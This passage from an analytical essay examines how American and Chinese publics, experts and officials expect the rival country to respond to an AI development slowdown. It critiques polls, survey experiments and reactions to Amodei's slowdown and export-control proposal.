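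The students are not typical of people in China, and AI has become far more capable since 2024. But in a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Lawfare, 69% of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. If that optimism extends to advanced AI, whether Chinese people want a pause could depend on what they expect of the United States only once more of them see the technology as dangerous.

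### How Chinese experts read the slowdown proposals

Commentators in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times made more specific predictions than those in any survey. Qi (2026) interviewed several of them for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* on 16 September, four days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving quickly. "No company will actually slow down," he said, adding that they all wanted others to slow down "while they keep running".

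Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade said technology companies were using the danger of runaway AI to protect their investments. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, said the United States always assumes that other countries will treat it as it would treat them, so it expects any country that gets ahead to push it down. If he is right, the United States would use a lead in the way it fears China would.

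None of the three is an expert on AI safety, and a state newspaper may not look for people who disagree with the official view. But their suspicion had a basis in Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. China's Foreign Ministry objected to this call to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

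The export controls in Amodei's proposal make a slowdown less risky for the United States, because they limit how far China can catch up in the meantime. But they also make the slowdown look insincere to the Chinese and make joint restraint less valuable to them, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. A proposal designed to win over House Speaker Mike Johnson could therefore confirm Ma's suspicions.

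Chinese scholars who regularly meet American experts describe the same distrust, but they don't treat it as final. CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Six months before Amodei's essay, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote that many in China believed American talk of security concealed a plan to contain their country. Xiao (2026) argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that both countries understand the risks of AI, and that the issue is whether they trust each other to act "with relative restraint and responsibility".

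Xiao also thinks the two countries have different ideas of how trust develops. Western governments often expect to build it through rules and transparency, whereas Chinese diplomats usually want trust before they cooperate. If so, an offer of mutual inspections might reassure Americans about China but do little to reassure China about the United States. Xiao therefore recommends steps that require little trust, such as exchanging information about AI accidents and setting up channels for a crisis. The agreements Trump and Xi reached in September 2026 were of this kind.

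In another essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that when trust is low, each side may see even a well-intentioned proposal as a strategic move. The Chinese response to Amodei's proposal is consistent with this, although it doesn't show whether the proposal was well intentioned.

Xiao's colleagues disagree about how much restraint to expect. Their essays appear with hers in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun Chenghao sees some bipartisan agreement in Washington that the United States has to engage with China on AI. But he expects distrust and the difficulty of verification to limit cooperation on nuclear weapons and other strategic systems.

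Qi Haotian, who writes about military AI, thinks neither country will make the first concession. He argues that their position is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which each country only wants to be safe but alarms the other by arming itself. He thinks both also want to use AI to shift the military balance in their own favour, which moves them closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance would not be enough to stop the race. He credits the United States with some restraint, citing a Pentagon directive that requires human judgment over the use of force and senior review of certain autonomous weapons. Someone could therefore expect the United States to limit how it uses AI without expecting it to develop AI more slowly.

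The scholars at CISS have their own reasons to sound hopeful, since they organise the talks and many of their readers are foreign. They may also know more than most commentators about what American experts say in private. Xiao writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, but she doesn't say that either group can get its government to act on those concerns.

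Some Chinese experts oppose a slowdown for reasons mostly unrelated to what the United States will do. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that China should not hinder AI because of "one concern or another" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He would prefer rules that make AI systems trustworthy.

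*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. Wang wrote that the United States and other military powers were planning research to widen their lead, and that China therefore urgently needed to catch up. This reasoning sustains a race equilibrium, but one article can't show how common it is.

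### How far to trust polls in China

People in China may hide their views from pollsters. Corvino and Li warn that fear of the security services could have led students to give acceptable answers instead of their real views, which is called preference falsification. The survey didn't ask for names, but to receive a payment of between 3 and 20 yuan, students had to supply their IDs for WeChat, China's main messaging app, and an ID can be traced to a person. Corvino and Li thought the questions about regulation and about cooperation with the United States were the most political, and on both the majority's answer matched the government's position.

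The students did give some sensitive answers. When they ranked the risks of AI, they put surveillance or loss of privacy first more often than any other risk, although the Chinese state uses AI for surveillance on a large scale. The question about a pause was probably less sensitive than the one about cooperation, so the opposition to a pause may be the more reliable result.

In the phone survey for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, interviewers called respondents on their own mobile numbers, so respondents had little reason to feel anonymous. On the questions about the United States, no more than 2% said they did not know enough to answer, and the published results record no refusals. At least 13% of Americans answered "don't know" when GovAI asked about cooperation with China on AI. The Chinese respondents may have had firmer opinions, or the interviewers may not have offered "don't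 know" as an option. People who were unsure may also have repeated what they had heard in the news.

The samples also don't fully represent the country. NORC lists 66% of the phone respondents as college graduates, far above the share among Chinese adults. Graduates were somewhat more likely than others to see the United States as a friend, so a more representative sample might have included even fewer people who saw it that way. CISS and China Pulse surveyed people online and used quotas to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region, but quotas can't correct for the absence of people who never join online surveys. For its annual poll in late 2025, also online, the Global Times questioned 3,578 people in more than 280 cities and weighted the results to match China's internet users.

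CISS's reporting is careless in places. CISS omits the base for the question on containment. It also reports that 94.78% of respondents "completely" supported countermeasures against American tariffs, but gives 55.64% for the control group and 48.76% for the group that read positive news. If the four groups were similar in size, the overall figure could not be that high even if everyone in the other two groups gave that answer.

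Foreign pollsters in China also depend on local firms. A China-based company supplied the panel for China Pulse, and a local firm made the calls for NORC. Chinese authorities regulate surveys for foreign organisations, so a local firm may turn down questions that could get it into trouble. This would affect what pollsters ask as well as what people answer. For example, a firm might readily ask whether the United States would break an AI agreement but hesitate to ask whether the Chinese government would.

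Kafura and colleagues mention the problems of self-censorship and China's closed media in their report, and staff from CISS, the Carter Center and the Chicago Council discussed their data and methods together in January 2026, according to CISS's *The 9th "China Forum Face-to-Face Dialogue" Successfully Held* (2026). The three organizations' surveys all found widespread distrust of the United States, both by phone and online, and with both Chinese and American sponsors. One bad sample is therefore unlikely to explain the distrust. But respondents in all three surveys faced the same government and media, so agreement between the surveys does not rule out self-censorship.

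Many respondents may also sincerely believe what official media tell them. In the CISS survey, 81% said they learned about other countries from news reports. People who have read for years that the United States wants to contain China may believe it, and that belief can sustain a race even if it came from official media.

A list experiment can help distinguish sincere answers from cautious ones. The pollster randomly divides people into two groups and shows one group, for example, four harmless statements. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would trust the United States to keep an AI agreement". People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 20% are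 probably hiding their trust. The published results from the surveys of Chinese opinion described here include no such experiment, so there is no good estimate of how much caution inflates the reported distrust.

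## What experts and policymakers expect

Officials decide on export controls, military programmes and treaties, and company leaders decide when to train the next model, so their expectations of the rival country directly affect the race. The expectations of most people who answer opinion polls matter only if they change what officials or companies do.

### Whose expectations set the pace

American controls on chip exports show how a belief held by a few people can become policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise partly because of the belief that whichever country first built human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. This belief, like Treasury Secretary Bessent's fear of China pulling away, makes holding back alone look disastrous.

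Officials may state such beliefs more bluntly in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke on background with President Biden's senior officials. The officials raised concerns about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but every conversation returned to the goal of keeping China from getting ahead. The account doesn't show how many officials thought this way, or whether any of them had considered a joint slowdown.

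Company leaders have to think about American rivals as well as Chinese ones. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI down. Experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain ground (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). An OpenAI executive certain that China would pause might therefore still race against Anthropic. American labs and policymakers also feared that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

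*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. This fits an assurance game, but their doubts may have been about the US government or inspectors' ability to detect cheating rather than about China.

Voters can still limit what leaders do by changing their incentives, even if leaders' expectations of China stay the same. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a survey in which voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency to regulate AI. The newspaper expected this to put pressure on lawmakers. For example, a senator who expects China to race might vote for limits anyway to keep her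 seat, and a president who expects China to hold back might avoid a treaty that voters would see as weak.

Legislators' public statements about the race are a poor guide to what they expect. Members of both parties invoke it to support very different policies, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Representative Andy Barr, for example, warned that the United States was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power plants. A legislator who wants more American power plants has a reason to say this even if he hasn't considered how China would respond to a pause. Anonymous surveys avoid part of this problem.

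### A likely route to an unlikely agreement

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). Experts were asked how coherent they expected international AI governance to be in 2035. They answered on a slider that ran from each major country having its own competing framework to all major countries following common rules with enforcement, which scored 100. More than 80% expected fragmentation, and the median answer was 29.

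Governance could be fragmented without a race if the United States and China each slowed their own labs under different laws. The two countries could also share rules on privacy and labelling while still developing AI as fast as possible.

In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, the experts also answered two separate questions about binding rules. One was how likely it was that a multilateral treaty with legal obligations on frontier AI, and a way to verify or enforce them, would be in force by 2035. The other was who would most likely have driven a binding framework, assuming one emerged. In answer to the second, more experts chose a US–China agreement than any other option, including the European Union and a process led by the United Nations.

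That result is a ranking, and the top-ranked option can still be very unlikely. An expert might see a 5% chance of a binding framework by 2035 and, if one emerged, a 40% chance that a US–China agreement had driven it. She could then name that agreement as the most likely driver while seeing only a 2% chance that it would lead to a binding framework by 2035.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect", but that is their own judgement. Their text does not state how likely the experts thought a treaty was, or what share chose the US–China agreement. The nearest figure for an absolute probability comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone. In October 2024, its users gave a 20% chance that both countries would be party to an AI treaty by 2030, and 30% by 2035, in *Will the US and China be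 party to any AI regulation treaty*. A treaty that only monitored AI development would count, and the forecast does not cover whether either country would comply.

In their list of takeaways, Brandt and Segal also write that more than 70% of experts saw a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, but the questionnaire did not ask which trigger was most likely. The experts separately rated how much each of seven possible events would change their forecasts if it happened within three years. Most thought that an accident would make governance more coherent, and most thought the same of a binding treaty, but they were not predicting that either event would happen.

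An expert might expect no treaty because she thinks the US Senate would reject it, not because she is pessimistic about China. CFR asked about the stability of US-China relations and about "competitive pressure producing reckless deployment decisions" as a source of conflict, but not about whether China would hold back if the United States did.

CFR recruited the experts from its own members and from partner institutes abroad, and it does not treat them as a representative sample. Of the 232 who described their background, 84% were based in North America and only 3%, about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. National governments employed 12%, and AI labs or infrastructure companies 10%, so only a minority worked for the organizations that determine how fast AI develops. The results therefore mostly show what well-connected American observers expect.

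A survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had a wider reach but a similar limitation. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries expected technology governance to see the greatest increase in international cooperation over the next decade, just ahead of climate change at 19%. Respondents could choose technology governance while expecting very little cooperation on anything.

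### Doubts about both countries' promises

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) asked China specialists directly whether each country would keep its promises, although the promises were about trade, not AI. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 79 former US officials and leading China experts, collected between 1 and 18 December 2025.

The specialists were divided on whether relations were improving. Most (57%) disagreed that relations were more stable than a year earlier, while 26% agreed. About a third expected relations to become more cooperative in 2026, a third expected them to become more antagonistic, and a third expected no major change. The year's agreements on AI incidents and on human control of military decisions suggest that the optimists had some basis for their view, at least about diplomacy.

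Trump and Xi had made a series of trade commitments in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025. The specialists' expectations were bleak.

| Expectation about the Busan commitments | Specialists (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Both countries will keep all of them | 3 |
| Both will keep some and fall short on others | Just over 50 |
| The US will keep its commitments but China will not | 13 |
| China will keep its commitments but the US will not | 0 |
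| Neither will keep its commitments | 34 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the specialists were much more sceptical of China, because 13% expected only China to break its word and nobody expected only the United States to. But the combined responses show that most specialists doubted both countries, with about 97% expecting China to fall short at least in part and about 84% expecting the same of the United States. China's record may explain some of the difference, since it bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021.

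If former American officials doubt that their own government will keep its promises, Chinese officials have good reason to doubt it too. An AI agreement would then need to reassure both countries, so inspecting only Chinese labs would not be enough. But trade is an imperfect guide, because a country can miss a target for soybean purchases through weak demand or carelessness, whereas breaking a limit on AI training would usually be deliberate.

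About 65% of the specialists thought China's strategy in the trade war was both offensive and defensive, 27% thought it was mainly offensive, and fewer than 10% mainly defensive. A government that sometimes responds in kind and sometimes seeks an advantage might either match an American pause or exploit it. None of the survey's 17 main questions was about AI.

### Who sees a threat, and what reassures them

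Officials seem to find China more threatening than other Americans do. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) compares about 1,270 US foreign-policy experts with 1,931 members of the public, surveyed in December 2022. The experts included 255 policymakers from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, 231 think-tank researchers and 789 academics.

The survey was about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways, pipelines and other infrastructure around the world. Respondents rated how much it threatened the American national interest on a scale from 0 to 6. Policymakers' ratings averaged 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those of the other groups, which were much closer to neutral.

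Republicans saw a greater threat than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 points among policymakers. The party gap among policymakers was about as large as the gap between policymakers and the other groups. If the policymakers were evenly split between the parties, the Democrats among them would still score roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points above the other groups' averages. A change of government could therefore change official views of China considerably without making them match the public's.

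Security experts saw more of a threat from China than other experts did, by about half a point among think-tank researchers, while East Asia experts saw less, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Lin and Ralston attribute these differences to professional training, since security experts tend to think in terms of great-power competition and past European wars. People who already fear China may also be more likely to choose a career in security.

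The survey included an experiment on what China could say to reassure Americans. All respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the programme's work in Africa overstated. A control group read nothing more, and Lin and Ralston randomly assigned each of the other respondents one of three reasons to read.

| Wang's reason | Type of signal | Main effects on perceived threat |
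| --- | --- | --- |
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | Costly signal | Fell by 0.50 among think-tank researchers |
| The programme creates growth that Africa and the US can share | Mutual gains | Fell by about 0.5 among Republican, security and East Asia experts |
| The US invests in Africa too, so criticism of China is a double standard | Fairness | Rose by about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

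A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice a country with hostile aims would be unwilling to make, such as forgiving African governments' debts to it. Appeals to fairness may have backfired because people who do not see China as an equal take a demand for equal treatment as a challenge.

None of the three reasons seemed to reassure policymakers, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the 255 policymakers were divided equally, each group had only about 64 people. When individual answers typically vary by 1.5 points around the average, two groups of that size will often differ by a quarter of a point by chance. The backlash against fairness is also uncertain among policymakers, but it is more reliable among the public, where each group had nearly 500 people. The result for think-tank researchers comes from groups of about 58, so it needs repeating.

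The direction of the gap between national security officials and the public probably carries over to AI, though its size may not. The direction seems to reflect the officials' work and politics more than anything particular to ports and railways. Threat ratings also don't measure what officials expect China to do. An official could find a Chinese programme threatening because it was effective, and still expect China to limit it in return for concessions.

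The experiment's signals are harder to apply to real statements. Chinese leaders appeal to both mutual gains and fairness when they talk about AI. In July 2026 President Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that he urged countries to embrace open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and presented the new body as an answer to poorer countries' demands for a greater say. If the experiment's results applied, many American experts would find the offer of shared technology more reassuring than the demand for a greater say. But an expert who fears that powerful AI will spread out of control might find open Chinese models more alarming than closed ones.

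A costly signal about AI would also be harder to believe than debt relief, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a Chinese data centre has stopped training a model, whereas an African government knows whether it still owes China money.

### What AI researchers think

In a survey from September and October 2019, AI researchers seemed less concerned than the American public about competition with China. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of US–China competition over AI scored lowest, at 1.77 out of 3. Americans in GovAI's 2018 survey gave it 2.52.

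The American public considered all 13 issues important, scoring them between 2.47 and 2.62, and was not especially worried about China. The researchers' scores for the other 12 issues ranged from 2.18 to 2.59, which makes their score for China stand out.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the wording may have caused the low score. A researcher could think the risks of competition were serious but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them, perhaps because companies and governments were themselves competing. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from China gave the issue 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with American degrees, but only 17 people with Chinese degrees answered, and the difference could be due to chance.

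Researchers gave this low score even though they had little trust in the Chinese government to shape AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), they rated it 0.38 on average, compared with 0.94 for the US government and 1.74 for the United Nations. Very few respondents did their research in China, so these are mainly the views of people working elsewhere.

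More recent surveys of AI experts have concentrated on the technology and its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. An expert who thinks superintelligence is distant has less to fear from either losing or winning an AI race.

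In mid-2026 the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Such a restriction would be a weak form of restraint, because a company could keep developing a model it had been stopped from releasing. The forecast also does not give separate probabilities for the three governments. The panel has also covered security and geopolitics, and its members would be well placed to estimate the chance that China would match an American slowdown.

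### Can public polls stand in for elite beliefs?

The evidence does not support estimating officials' views by simply adjusting public polls to be more pessimistic. Policymakers saw more of a Chinese threat than the public did, while AI researchers gave competition with China a lower priority. AI experts are, however, more worried than the public about the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 35% among members of the public.

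These differences could pull decision-makers in opposite directions. An official who is more alarmed than the public about China would have more reason to race, while a lab scientist who is more alarmed about AI would have more reason to want everyone to stop. Averaging their views into one "elite" opinion would hide the disagreement that matters most inside a government or company.

Researchers and journalists have reached different conclusions about whether leaders and voters agree. RAND described the American public and government policy as "in sync", at least for now, because most people wanted the United States to lead in AI. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports a disconnect between people in power and voters, based on a poll for a coalition of artists and writers who want limits on AI. Both can be right, because voters can share officials'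 wish for the United States to lead without accepting less safety to achieve it.

Public polls are therefore a poor substitute for asking officials and company leaders what they expect. They are more useful for judging whether voters would let a government slow down. Among voters, 74% had no trust in China's Communist Party to keep an AI agreement, and distrust might be even more common among national security officials if the gap that Lin and Ralston found extends to AI.

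Officials' expectations are not necessarily more accurate than the public's. Jeffrey Friedman, whose work Lin and Ralston cite, studied about 2,000 national security officials and found that statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. If an official is 90% sure that China would race, and is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's study, the chance that China would hold back is 42% rather than 10%. With the illustrative payoffs, that is still below the threshold belief of 67%, but above the 33% threshold for someone who thinks holding back alone would be tolerable. Friedman's figure is an average, and officials may judge China better or worse than that.

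Polling officials in Washington is practical. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports the results on their own use of AI. A similar survey could easily include a few questions about how China would respond to a pause.

The views of Chinese officials are much harder to study. Scholars at Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, predicted that American technology restrictions would become "systemic containment" whichever party won the midterm elections, but Chinese officials may not agree. The survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities covered people who might hold power in twenty years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking AI experts in both countries which risks they see and how to address them, and predicts many contradictory answers. Researchers could also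 ask the experts how likely the other country would be to match a slowdown, which would give the first direct comparison of what the two groups expect of each other.

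## Whether expectations about the rival change

If people in the United States and China change their minds about each other easily, a race that rests on distrust may be easier to end, but also easier to start. An American who reads that China has tightened its AI safety rules might like China more, might want the United States to cooperate with it, or might think China more likely to match an American slowdown. Only the last response corresponds to p, the probability that the rival holds back, and researchers have measured such expectations far less often than feelings or policy preferences.

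### Feelings about the other country

A short news report can change how Chinese people rate the United States, at least for a few minutes. In its 2025 survey, CISS had three groups read news about US–China trade before rating the United States out of 100, while a control group gave a rating without reading any news.

| News | Average rating of the United States |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.67 |
| Positive | 48.05 |
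| Neutral | 49.82 |
| Negative | 35.27 |

Neutral news raised the rating at least as much as positive news did. People who read nothing had still seen earlier media coverage, and a neutral report may have been friendlier than that coverage.

The news had less effect on what people believed about the trade war. In every group, about 47% to 52% thought both countries were losing. The news may have had some effect on policy preferences, since complete support for countermeasures against American tariffs was about seven points lower among those who read positive news than in the control group.

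One result suggests that the groups differed before they read anything. In the control group, which read nothing, 57% were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, the highest share in any group and well above the 33% for the whole sample. People who had just read negative news rated the United States lower than the control group did, yet were more willing to go there. CISS does not report how many people were in each group or whether it assigned them at random.

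Chinese views of the United States also improved between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. The average favourability score rose from 1.85 to 2.38 out of 5, and the share who thought relations had improved over the past year rose from 8% to 28%. The experiment may explain part of the second increase, because CISS asked about relations after showing people the news, and two of the four groups had read positive or neutral reports.

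Americans' feelings toward China have changed by similar amounts outside experiments. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports seven RMG Research polls that asked voters whether China was an enemy or an ally.

| Date | Could voters answer "neither"? | Enemy (%) | Ally (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | No | 55 | 14 |
| September 2023 | Yes | 56 | 9 |
| June 2025 | Yes | 48 | 14 |
| January 2026 | Yes | 55 | 11 |
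| March 2026 | Yes | 61 | 11 |
| 11–12 May 2026 | Yes | 47 | 11 |
| 18–19 May 2026 | No | 45 | 19 |

The share fell by 14 points between March, when it was 61%, and 11–12 May, a drop too large to be due to chance. The late May figure of 45% isn't directly comparable, because the pollsters had dropped the "neither" option by then. The fall isn't evidence of a steady decline, since the share in June 2025 was almost the same as on 11–12 May, and it rose by 13 points before falling again.

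Fewer people call China an enemy, but that doesn't mean many trust its leaders. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll of 1,068 adults from 18 to 22 May, 16% had a favourable opinion of President Xi and 44% had an unfavourable one.

### Support for policies

GovAI tested whether messages about an AI arms race would change the policies Americans wanted. After the passage on the start of an "AI arms race" that everyone in its 2018 survey read, about a quarter read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three messages:

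- A nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked government memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- A warning described how the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a third world war.
- An appeal to common humanity repeated the description of the danger, but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could also do good if people managed it properly.

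Respondents to GovAI's questionnaire then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | People | Invest more: agree / disagree (%) | Cooperate: agree / disagree (%) |
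| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 510 | 49 / 14 | 49 / 16 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48 / 17 | 46 / 19 |
| Warning | 493 | 46 / 20 | 50 / 16 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50 / 13 | 51 / 15 |

According to GovAI, only the warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points and the share who disagreed rose by 6, so the 27% can't be a change in percentage points.

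The 27% matches the fall in the average score. GovAI scored answers from 2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree) and gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average (GovAI, 2019). Based on the published percentages, the average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, or by 27% before rounding. If GovAI had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, it would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%. The warning therefore had a small effect, and the 27% is large only because the starting score was close to zero.

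Even the small effect is uncertain. The appeal to common humanity described the same danger in the same words but did not reduce support for military investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's optimism may have offset the warning. The effect could also be due to chance. GovAI compared each of three messages with no message on two statements. Under the usual 5% standard, six such comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

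The nationalist message may have failed to raise support for military investment because everyone had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to hearing about a race for the first time.

*Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* reports an experiment in which reminders of a Chinese threat made Democrats and Republicans favour a more assertive foreign policy, by similar amounts. If views on AI policy follow the same pattern, politicians who talk about a Chinese threat could increase support for racing in both parties.

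The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project fits this, since support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after the questions about China. But 43% had agreed that China leading in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development at home, so at least 10% of voters held that view and still did not support developing AI as quickly as possible.

The order of the questions may have contributed to the rise. In the project's summary, the question about whether the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an AI agreement comes before the repeated question about speed. If the interviews followed that order, three-quarters of voters had just said they had no trust in the party, and some may have changed their answers because they were still thinking about Chinese cheating.

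Napolitan's polls show that voters' feelings towards China can change while their policy preferences stay almost the same. The share of voters calling China an enemy fell by 10 points between the August 2022 and late May 2026 polls, both of which left out the "neither" option. Over the same period, support for recognising Taiwan as independent went from 67% to 66%, and support for helping to defend it went from 49% to 47%.

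Information about the stakes made a much bigger difference. When the pollsters told the same voters that Taiwan supplies 90% of the world's most advanced chips, support for defending it rose from 47% to 65%. In 2022, the increase was from 49% to 63%. The message was about how much the United States could lose, not what China would do, so in the game it changes the payoffs but not p.

### Seeing the race from the other side

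Many scholars have hoped that people would become less suspicious of a rival if they saw the situation from its point of view. That might ease a security dilemma, because each country would realise how much its own defences alarm the other.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found thinking consistent with a security dilemma in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Encouraging people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. According to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, perspective taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

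In the case of AI, an American who imagines being a Chinese official might realise that export controls look to China like an attempt to keep it down, and favour relaxing them. Or she might decide that, in China's position, she would use an American pause to catch up, and so become more pessimistic about restraint.

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph on how American national security staff can better understand China, identifies a bias behind the second reaction. American observers tend to assume that others think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to see the other side as an adversary. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary for anticipating Chinese decisions, but recommends a broader set of ways to understand how Chinese leaders think.

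*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports experiments with nearly 5,000 Americans, some of whom took the perspective of China's or India's leader before answering questions about international treaties. Taking a leader's perspective had mixed effects, which depended on which party people supported.

Giving people reasons to fear the rival less may not work either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) report experiments they conducted in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that scholars expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fears feed the other's. None of these easily reduced the threat people perceived. The last reminder is close to the argument that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling, so hearing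 that argument may not make people less suspicious.

Governments have had more success in persuading their own citizens to accept compromise. The University of Hong Kong page summarises several experiments by Quek on Chinese public opinion. In one, with Samuel Chan, methods the Chinese government uses to calm anti-foreign feeling made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though their feelings towards it didn't always change. In another, a 2015 experiment with Alastair Iain Johnston, people were more willing to accept concessions in a territorial dispute if their leader appealed to China's peaceful identity or accepted United Nations mediation, but less willing if the leader backed down because of American military threats.

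These results suggest that Chinese leaders could persuade the public to accept restraint, but that American pressure might make this harder. During the trade war, Quek and John Koo found that the Chinese government could limit the political damage from backing down by presenting the outcome as a win. A competing American claim of victory could undermine that message, even if the United States was the side that had backed down. An American president who called a joint slowdown a victory over China could therefore also make it harder for Xi to keep to it.

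### Expected conduct

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* is the only known AI experiment to measure expected conduct directly, and it had only 42 participants. They were volunteers from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. They estimated the probability of four cooperative actions by the United States and China. About half had first imagined being the US president and having just learned of a Chinese AI breakthrough.

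The volunteers who had imagined the crisis gave higher estimates. Perhaps thinking about a crisis makes people expect governments to cooperate out of fear. But with about 21 people in each group, a difference of about 8 points would often arise by chance if individual estimates typically vary by 25 points. The volunteers were also far more interested in AI than most people.

GovAI may already have better evidence. Immediately after reading the arms-race messages, its respondents estimated how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on several AI problems. The published tables combine all respondents' answers, but GovAI planned to release the full data. Researchers could then compare the estimates of people who read different messages to see whether rhetoric about a race makes cooperation seem less possible. About 1,200 people answered for each problem, or 300 per message, which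 is enough to detect a difference of roughly seven points.

Even a large change in expectations might not change many people's choices. Suppose again that the 2018 estimates for cooperation on safe AI were estimates of whether China would hold back, and that new information raised all of them by ten percentage points. With a threshold belief of 0.67, only people who started between 57% and 67% would change their choice. If answers were spread evenly within each range on the questionnaire, about 9% of respondents would be in that group. A fall of ten points would also push only a minority into racing.

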